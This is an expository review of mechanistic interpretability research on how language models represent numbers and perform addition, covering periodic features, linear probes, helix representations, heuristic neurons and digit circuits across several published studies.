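A spectrum plots the strength of each wave against its frequency, so a strong wave appears as a spike. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 and older methods that only produce word vectors. They also found spikes at the same periods without using a model, in counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit.

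A list of word counts can't add, so a spike can't by itself show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic. Fu and colleagues therefore asked whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, and the remainder after division by 2 shows whether the number is even or odd. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. With *T* possible remainders,

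κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

so guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 100%. A κ of 85% on the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9, or 86.5%.

A transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM, each with roughly 300 million weights, were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Gated DeltaNet is a recent design that updates a running memory as it reads, and the LSTM is an older design of that kind, from 1997.

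| Source of the numbers | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, even or odd | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Word counts, no model | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer did, yet its last digits were unreadable.

Fu and colleagues explain how this can happen in their Theorem 1. They group the numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 by their remainder when divided by *T*, where *N* is a multiple of *T*. They write Φ for the total power of all the waves that repeat every *T* numbers.

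1. If Φ = 0, no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance.
2. For any *T* of at least 2, however large a power *C* and however small a margin ε one chooses, there are embeddings with Φ greater than *C* from which no linear probe can read the remainder with accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

A probe therefore needs the waves, but they aren't enough. The proof uses the fact that Φ/*N* equals the average squared distance between each group's mean and the overall mean. The waves depend only on the groups' means, but a probe's ability to separate the groups also depends on how widely the members of each group scatter around their mean.

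Part 1 is slightly too strong. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so Φ = 0, but the rule "negative means even" gets four of the six right. The statement holds for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their linear probes, because its best fit ignores the embedding when the groups have equal sizes and equal means.

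A simplified version of their construction makes part 2 concrete. Let each number from 0 to 99 have an embedding with a single entry,

*e*(*n*) = *r* + *Bm*

where *r* is the last digit, *m* is the tens digit and *B* is a constant. For 47, *r* = 7 and *m* = 4.

With *B* = 0.05, the number 47 has the value 7.2. The ten numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.45, and those that end in 8 start at 8. The groups don't overlap, so a linear probe with a boundary in each gap can classify every last digit correctly.

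With *B* = 1, the value of 47 is 7 + 4 = 11. The numbers 29, 38, 56, 65, 74, 83 and 92 also have the value 11, and all eight numbers end in different digits. A reader given the value 11 has to pick one final digit, so it can be right about only one of the eight. It can also be right about only one number for each of the other values. There are 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, so no reader of any kind can get more than 19 of the 100 numbers right.

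The numbers ending in *r* average *r* + 4.5*B*, so the means of neighbouring groups are exactly 1 apart in both cases, and Φ is 825 in both. At *B* = 1 the wave of period 10 still has more than 80 times the power of either neighbouring frequency, so a researcher who looked only at the spectrum would see a clear spike. Only the scatter within each group has changed. The variance of the group means is 400 times the variance within a group when *B* = 0.05, and equal to it when *B* = 1.

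However, a representation can contain a digit that a linear probe can't read. With *B* = 10, *e*(*n*) is simply *n*, so it fully determines the last digit. A linear probe still can't exceed 19% accuracy, because it can only divide the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each.

In the trained LSTM, the scatter within groups was much larger than the differences between them. Fu and colleagues found that the best separation between groups along any single direction was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. When they gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a transformer, κ rose to 85% for whether a number was even or odd and 39% for its last digit.

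To find out where readable digits come from, the following experiments kept the same architecture but gave the transformer less to learn from during training.

| Change during training | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| The model sees 8 tokens at a time | 51.7% |
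| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| The model sees 2 tokens at a time | 40.6% |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 28.8% |
| A random number replaces each number, with overall frequencies kept | Near 0 |

The spikes survived all these changes because even random replacement preserves how often each number occurs, which is enough to produce them. How readable the digits were depended on the words around each number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context. It also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the weights. The transformer reached 85.4% with one optimizer and 72.1% with another.

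These results weaken any argument that relies on a spectrum alone. Fu and colleagues give as an example the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, two of whom led the new study. But the earlier conclusion about GPT-2 XL still holds, because the filtering experiments had already shown that the model used the waves, and the new probes of that model gave a κ of 99.4% for the last digit. Across eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, probes read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, the probes performed at chance in Llama 3 8B but reached 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3.

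It is unclear whether a readable last digit helps a model add. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained on text whose numbers had been replaced at random. But the replacement also removed everything else that text can teach about numbers, so readable digits may not be the reason.

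Another experiment suggests that a model can add even when probes cannot read the numbers' last digits from its embeddings. The researchers trained transformers from random weights on nothing but sums. When each number was long enough to need several three-digit tokens, probes could read the last digits almost perfectly. Such a model has to produce each three-digit piece of the total separately, and each piece is a sum that wraps round at 1,000. When every number fitted in one token, the probes stayed near chance, yet one of these models still learned to solve sums that were not in its training data. It must have represented the numbers in a way the probes could not read.

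### A helix that carries the sum

To find out whether models add with such a representation, researchers have to replace it and check whether the answer changes. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did this for sums *a* + *b* of numbers from 0 to 99. They tested GPT-J, which solved 80.5% of the sums, Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%).

They proposed that the residual stream at the token for *a* has the form

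*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · *g*(*a*)

*g*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The list *g*(*a*) has nine entries. The first grows linearly with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 47 is at 252° on the circle with period 10, because its last digit is 7 and each step of 1 is 36°. On the circle with period 100, it is at 169.2°. The matrix *C* converts the nine entries into a full activation vector. One circle combined with the linear entry traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

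The researchers estimated *C* separately for each layer by compressing the activations to 100 dimensions and running a linear regression. In GPT-J, the fitted shape showed the expected circles and a nearly straight line. A good fit could still merely describe the activations, so they used it in activation patching.

The researchers gave the model a problem with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the vector that the formula gives for *a*, rather than the real activation for *a*. The formula's vector leaves out everything in the real activation that the nine entries can't express. If the score for the correct total of *a* and *b* still recovers, the omitted part wasn't needed.

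In GPT-J, at the most effective layer for each method, the real activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The dials without the steady term raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. The nine directions along which the real activations vary most raised it by 6.13, although the researchers chose them without assuming any shape.

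A helix with nine adjustable terms could fit chance patterns in the data, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. It still did better than the nine directions of greatest variation. They also fitted a helix after shuffling which activation belonged to which number. Patching with this version had no meaningful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to make just any arrangement of numbers work. Separately, they fitted a circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3. The missing numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

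Finally, they removed only the helix directions from the activation, which damaged the model's answers about as much as removing the entire activation. Together, the patching and the ablation show that GPT-J needs the helix to add and little else from that token.

The dials also seem to provide precision that the straight line lacks. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variation in position. They then added numbers by summing the numbers' positions on this line and choosing the nearest total. For totals below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A probe can therefore recover a number's size very accurately from a representation too imprecise for exact addition.

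### From two helices to an answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the dials. This procedure is called the Clock algorithm, and other researchers first described it in small networks trained on modular addition. For 47 + 28, the dial of period 10 starts at 252° for 47 and turns another 288° for 28. The total is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of the digit 5. On the dial of period 100, 169.2° + 100.8° = 270°. Both 75 and 175 have that position, so the steady term must distinguish them.

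In GPT-J the proposed procedure has four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the total.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

This agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' finding in the same model that attention brings in the numbers and later MLPs produce the total. The new work adds evidence about what these components carry. At some layers, replacing the last token's activation with a nine-term helix for the total worked better than replacing it with a version built from the 27 directions of greatest variation. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 20 mainly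 delivered the helices for *a* and *b*.

The researchers also kept about 1% of the neurons intact and set the rest to their average values, and GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. They modelled the input to each of the intact neurons as a mixture of waves in *a*, *b* and the total. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

But they couldn't isolate the central step, in which two helices become one. Turning a dial by the right amount would require something like the identity

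cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and they didn't find the model computing these products. They know what goes into the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, and infer the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account of the same stage, in which individual neurons each apply a simple numerical rule, and the helix by itself doesn't exclude it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix worked well for the first number but less well for the total, so this more accurate model may combine the Clock with other methods. GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, so the results may not extend to three-digit numbers. The researchers also compared the helix with the nine directions of greatest variation on five other tasks in GPT-J. The helix did better when the model subtracted 23 or judged whether a number was even. It did worse when the model divided by 5 and rounded down, multiplied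 by 1.5 or solved *x* − *a* = 0. The model probably uses some additional structure for those three tasks.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses the same features to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" According to the paper, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later layers convert 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers moved activations between ordinary sums and questions about months, the answers changed in predictable ways. Earlier work had found months arranged in a circle inside language models, but by this account Llama does not answer by moving six places round a circle of twelve. An arrangement that a researcher can see in the activations may therefore not be the one the model calculates with.

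### When reading and use come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, directly compared whether a number can be read inside a model with whether the model uses it. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10 in each image, until it made no errors on the test images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model takes its answer from that token.

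Huang and Chang showed the model one image with objects A and B and another with only A. They saved the activation at A's patch from the first image and inserted it at A's patch while the model processed the second. This doesn't add an object, since A is in both images, but in the middle layers it changed the answer from 1 to 2. The reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could read the total only weakly from object patches at that depth.

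In the final layers, by contrast, probes read the count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer changed the answer. Probes of the CLS token also passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. By the final layers, attention may have stopped carrying information from the patches to the CLS token, so the count in the patches remains there unused. In the middle layers, attention is still carrying information to the CLS token, which could cancel the effect of a swap.

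The study's evidence is stronger for information that is readable but unused. The middle-layer patches may hold only a partial signal, such as the presence of another object, which later layers use to work out the total. In a test with three objects, inserting the rectangle's activation into a run that showed only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A partial signal would have this effect, and a probe trained to find the total would mostly miss it. The study also covers only one small model and artificial images, but it is enough to refute the general claim that a model must be using any count that a probe can read accurately.

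In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for the same gap during language model training. The study used eight snapshots of each of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, and four families of template tasks, none of them arithmetic. At each snapshot, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target property from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction to the stream to see whether it affected the model's answer. Xun used random directions of the same length as a baseline.

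On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.990 from the earliest snapshot, at step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' answers took much longer to reflect the property. In the largest model, the score based on its answers began at 0.524 and reached 0.909 only at the last snapshot. Pushing along the probe's direction did no better or worse than a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer the wrong way. It helped in one, which is about as many successes as chance would produce in 48 tests.

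Xun's experiment shows internal representations becoming readable, but not becoming causal as its subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", suggests. The probe directions never gained a reliable influence, even by the end of training. A probe that succeeds after 1,000 steps may be detecting differences in the templates' wording rather than an answer the model has computed. In the two largest models, the measurements were also too noisy to detect an effect as large as the biggest one in the study. The results left Xun's two main preregistered hypotheses undecided, and a repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

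The pushes could also fail for a simpler reason. A probe finds a direction that is good for reading a property, but the model's later layers may read that property along a different one. The null results therefore show only that these directions had little detectable influence, and the models may still have used the property. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching avoids this problem because it replaces the entire activation at a number's token, so any later layer that reads the number there has to read the helix.

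## Does the model follow an arithmetic procedure or combine many partial rules?

The helix experiments on GPT-J showed what goes into its middle MLP layers and what comes out, but not how the model gets from two numbers to their total. It could follow a general procedure, such as adding column by column or adding angles as in the Clock account, or it could combine partial rules. To find out, several groups have traced short sums through the network, in some cases down to single neurons.

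### The route of a short sum

Stolfo and colleagues worked out the basic route by swapping activations between questions and scoring each component by its *indirect effect*. Suppose the model is reading a question whose answer is *r*′, and the researcher inserts an activation from a question whose answer is *r*. If *P* is the model's probability for an answer before the swap and *Q* is its probability afterwards, then

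indirect effect = ½ × [ (*Q*(*r*) − *P*(*r*)) / *P*(*r*) + (*P*(*r*′) − *Q*(*r*′)) / *Q*(*r*′) ]

In an invented example, a swap that raises *r* from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers *r*′ from 0.60 to 0.40 scores ½ × (4 + 0.5) = 2.25. Because both terms are relative changes, a component could score 4.5 just by raising *r* from 0.0001 to 0.001, which would leave the model's answer unchanged. The measure is useful for ranking components, but it doesn't show how much of the answer a component controls.

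Information about the operation takes the same path through the model as information about the numbers. When Stolfo and colleagues kept 11 and 7 but changed "sum" to "product", swapping activations affected the answer in the early MLPs at the operator word, then in attention and the later MLPs at the last token. GPT-J solved fewer than 10% of problems with three numbers, so the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, until it solved about 40%. Its later MLPs had a strong effect at the last token only after this fine-tuning.

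*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports a similar split between attention layers and MLPs in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion weights and 44 layers. The paper uses early decoding, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. On problems such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", the first number was the top-ranked token after at least one attention layer in 49% of cases, and the second number in 45%. Neither number appeared among the top tokens after an MLP. The correct total appeared only around layers 35 to 40, or from about layer 26 when all the numbers were below 100. GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums without fine-tuning, showed no such split.

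Early decoding revealed only one of the two numbers in 64% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model works like a function that takes the visible number as its argument and gradually transforms the other number into the result. But early decoding detects only information that already takes the form of a next-token prediction. In the researchers' own swap experiments, the plus sign became the leading token at layer 37, yet replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the output for a minus sign cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The model was therefore using the operator more than 20 layers before early decoding revealed it, and the second number may have been hidden in the same way.

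### Neurons that respond to numerical patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic, down to individual neurons. The problems were expressions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an answer that fitted in one token. For each operation, they took 100 problems the model had answered correctly and replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They kept the components with the largest indirect effects and tested the resulting circuit on another 100 problems per operation.

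In Llama 3 8B, the circuit handles 226 − 68 in three steps:

1. The first MLP layer adds numerical detail at each number's own token. One of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and another to numbers above 100, such as 226.
2. Attention heads copy the 226, the minus sign and the 68 to the last position. One head in layer 16 handles the first number, one in layer 15 the second, and one in layer 2 the operator.
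3. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards turn this information into scores for the possible answers. From about that layer, a linear probe can read the answer at the last position.

Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

To measure the circuit's *faithfulness*, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own, the researchers set every other component to its average activation. They then divided the correct answer's score by the highest score that any token received. If this ratio is *N*,

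faithfulness = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(nothing)) / (*N*(full model) − *N*(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but it isn't an accuracy. *N* is 1 only when the correct answer comes first. If *N* were 0.5 for "nothing" and 0.98 for the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.96, yet on at least some problems a wrong answer would have scored higher.

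Only a few neurons in the later MLPs had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. They defined five types of *heuristic neuron*, which is one that responds to such a pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it.

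| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron raises the score of 0 |
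| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and don't directly make the right answer more likely. They seem to prepare information for later layers.

By this scheme, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation fitted at least one type, but the criterion was fairly loose. For a rule that matched *k* problems, the researchers took the *k* problems on which the neuron contributed most and accepted the label if at least 60% of them matched the rule. "The first number is even" covers about half of all problems, so a neuron whose contribution didn't depend on parity would score about 50%. The labels therefore describe tendencies, and a neuron can miss many of the problems its rule covers.

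The ablations are better evidence because they test whether the labels predict which answers will fail. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems the model had solved that matched the rule and 100 that didn't, then set all the neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the matching problems, and by less on the others. They then took individual problems and removed the neurons that best fitted the rules each problem matched. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. As discussed earlier, zero is not a neutral value for a neuron, but in both experiments the comparison group received the same treatment.

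The researchers also compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones. On average, the failed problems matched more heuristic neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed because it lacked a suitable rule. Total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems. The rules therefore explain the model's successes better than its failures.

Nikankin and colleagues tracked when the neurons developed across snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier snapshot, the ones that would last until the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model probably didn't switch from a different method after step 23,000, though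 it could have done so earlier.

However, even after training finished, Pythia-6.9B solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions. Its 75% on division is less impressive because half of those problems have answers that round down to 0. GPT-J solved 23% of the additions, a much lower share than in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on numbers below 100. Since the circuit analysis used only solved problems, it covers only a minority of additions in these two models. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3 8B, which solved 97% of the additions.

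### How partial rules can produce an exact answer

None of the rules in the table is enough to solve 226 − 68, but a few of them together are. Suppose four neurons each add one point to every answer that fits their rule:

- the answer is between 150 and 180
- the answer is even
- the answer leaves 3 when divided by 5
- the tens digit is 5

Only 158 gets all four points. Every other number, including 153, 168, 178 and 258, gets at most three. If a researcher removes the tens-digit neuron, 158, 168 and 178 tie with three points each, and a small effect from elsewhere in the network can determine which one the model outputs. A model with thousands of overlapping rules would often still get the answer right after losing some of them, which may be why removing one type of neuron only partly reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy.

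Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model in work Anthropic published in 2025, and found that one path estimates the size of the total while another works out its last digit. When explaining its answer, the model instead described carrying, possibly repeating texts that teach addition.

The size path has to place the total in the nineties, but the tens digits alone show only that it lies between 80 and 98. That range includes both 85 and 95, so knowing that the last digit is 5 doesn't settle the answer. To choose 95, the size path must also take some account of the 6 and the 9, which means handling the carry in another form.

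An estimate within 4 of the true total is accurate enough. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the number nearest the estimate with the correct last digit is the right one. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten isn't accurate enough here, because 40 + 60 = 100 is equally far from 95 and 105. Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2, so the sum is off by at most 4, and here it gives 35 + 60 = 95.

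A model could therefore add any two numbers below 100 exactly by using two small tables. One would hold the sum of every pair of the 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, which takes 441 entries, and the other would hold the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 pairs of digits. Together they need 541 entries, compared with 10,000 for memorizing every sum. For numbers below 1,000, however, the same method needs 40,501 entries. Adding column by column needs only 200 (the 100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carry), however long the numbers are. Partial rules can be as accurate as a procedure within a fixed range, but rules of this kind need many more entries as the numbers get longer.

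### Separate neurons for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier paper from the same German group (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), looked for neurons that handle one digit of the answer. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B three-digit sums and differences that needed no carrying or borrowing. They included a neuron in the units circuit if its activation reliably distinguished one pair of units digits from another, for example 7 + 1 from 3 + 2. They chose neurons for the tens and hundreds circuits in the same way.

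They then swapped one circuit's activations at a time between two problems, a test for which the hypothesis predicted an exact answer. While the model worked on 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, they inserted the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. If the circuits are separate, the model should answer 573, which is the answer to neither problem. The main tests used pairs of problems that had one number in common. For pairs with the same first number, the table gives the proportion in which the model switched to exactly the predicted answer.

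| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are far above chance. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a hundreds swap on addition problems raised the average probability of the answer it was predicted to produce from 0.23% to 45.79%. But Baeumel and colleagues tried several thresholds for admitting neurons to each circuit and reported results for the best one, so the rates are somewhat inflated.

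The separation is also incomplete, since swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B disturbed more than the last digit. The original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The predicted answer gained 31, and the answer that took both its tens and its units from the other problem gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that don't combine the two answers' digits in any way.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit circuits. They examined the 20 neurons in each circuit and layer that best distinguished the digits, and found that many matched the types Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, a neuron that responds to even answers belonged to the units circuit, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. Baeumel and colleagues describe this comparison as small and qualitative. If it holds more widely,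 the rules are more organized than Nikankin and colleagues' phrase "bag of heuristics" implies.

### Carries and longer numbers

Addition requires more than independent digit circuits, because in many sums one digit affects the next. Baeumel and colleagues therefore repeated the swap in Llama 3 8B with a sum that involves a carry. The model was again adding 347 and 231 to get 578, but the units activations now came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit also passes on the carry, or 572 if it supplies only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose by far the most. A similar swap of the tens circuit mostly produced 528, without the carry, instead of 628.

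An answer of 582 wouldn't have proved that the model carries. Llama could also have reached it by combining a rough estimate of 578 with a last digit of 2 and picking the nearest number that ends in 2, since 582 is 4 away from the estimate and 572 is 6 away. The result therefore counts against this simple method, at least in Llama. It is consistent with a model that sets the tens digit separately.

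This result doesn't rule out a column-by-column procedure, however. The researchers chose the neurons using problems without carries, so they couldn't have selected a neuron that responds only when two digits add up to 10 or more. The carry may pass through neurons that the swap didn't change. Baeumel and colleagues likewise conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

Longer numbers would be a harder test for partial rules, but most of this evidence comes from numbers and answers that fit in one token. The exception is Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit per token. Baeumel and colleagues studied how it produces the first digit of a three-digit answer and found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit in only a few layers and no units circuit. They connect this to their earlier finding that models compute only one digit beyond the one they are about to write, to check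 for a carry.

A model with that limit should make predictable mistakes. In 347 + 253, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the tens digits to 9. The units digits determine whether the answer begins with 5 or 6. Here, 7 + 3 produces a carry that passes through the tens column and makes the total 600. A model that computes only one digit ahead can't determine which first digit is correct. If it fails mainly when the next pair of digits adds up to 9, it is using a partial rule for carries, because a complete column-by-column procedure would handle that case like any other.

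Errors near the edges of rules could provide similar evidence for short numbers. If a neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180, its effect may weaken near 150 and 180, and the model should then make more mistakes there. But the ranges of different neurons overlap, so an answer at the edge of one neuron's range may lie in the middle of another's. Removing one group of neurons would allow a more specific prediction. In the invented example above, removing the tens-digit neuron should turn 158 into 168 or 178, not 157. Nikankin and colleagues report how much accuracy fell after such removals, but not which wrong answers the model gave.

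The filtering experiments on the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL did examine the wrong answers. With the slow waves filtered out of its MLPs, the model got the size of the answer wrong but its last digit right, as one would expect if separate signals determined size and last digit.

### Numerals, words and code

If a model computes its answers, the way a problem is written shouldn't matter much to the part that calculates. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as bare expressions, short word problems and Python code, then ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, keeping the top 100 to 500 shared neurons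 per layer preserved nearly all of the later MLPs' contribution. Removing the shared neurons made faithfulness drop quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers also looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. For multiplication it corrected 80–85%. For division it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when the activations came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

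Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that the failures come from the state of its neurons. But the two runs used the same numbers, so they had the same correct answer. By the later layers, the transplanted neurons may already encode much of that answer, and the transplant could succeed by supplying it. In that case, the result would still show that the formats share an output stage, but not that the model calculates in the same way in each.

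The neurons' roles were also less stable than one would expect from the recovery rates, since most neurons kept part but not all of their role when the format changed. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. For addition, the figure was 53.9%, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A more lenient measure, the overlap between a neuron's types in two formats, averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

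These results can't show whether the model follows a procedure or combines a set of rules. Both the adding model and the rule model would give the same answer in words as in numerals, as long as attention delivers the same numbers to the last position. The results are evidence against the idea that the model uses unrelated methods for the two formats.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked how much arithmetic circuits share with those for language. They studied five open models with two to eight billion weights on ten tasks, and defined each task's circuit as the 2.5% of connections that an approximate form of patching ranked highest. They then ran one task using the circuit from another. On their scale, 1 means that the circuit fully restores the model's normal preference for the correct answer, and 0 means that it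 restores none of it. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out an expression | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

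The circuits for "2 * 12 + 3" and "two times twelve plus three" are nearly interchangeable, which agrees with Naganna and colleagues' results. Arithmetic circuits failed on the grammar task, but the grammar circuit scored 0.24 on sums. That is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score, and the spelling circuit reached 80% of it, although spelling involves no calculation. Some connections in the grammar and spelling circuits may only carry numbers or prepare the output. Arithmetic and language separated more clearly when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task.

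Another task from Kisako and colleagues bears more directly on whether the model follows steps. They asked models to name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 × 5 in 6 + 2 × 5. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for naming that part scored 0.57 on this task. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.36, hardly better than the three grammar and vocabulary circuits, which scored 0.31 to 0.35. The researchers suggest that the model may combine several terms at once, perhaps using heuristics, instead of working through the expression in order. The scores are only weak evidence for this, because a model could follow the order of operations when it calculates but use different connections to name the first step.

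### Where the accounts conflict

The two neuron studies found circuits of very different sizes. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer of Llama 3 8B. In the same model, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of Baeumel and colleagues' digit circuits for addition. These figures are compatible because the two groups selected neurons by different criteria. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons whose replacement changed the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activations distinguished the digits. As with information found by a probe, the information a neuron carries about a digit can contribute little to the answer.

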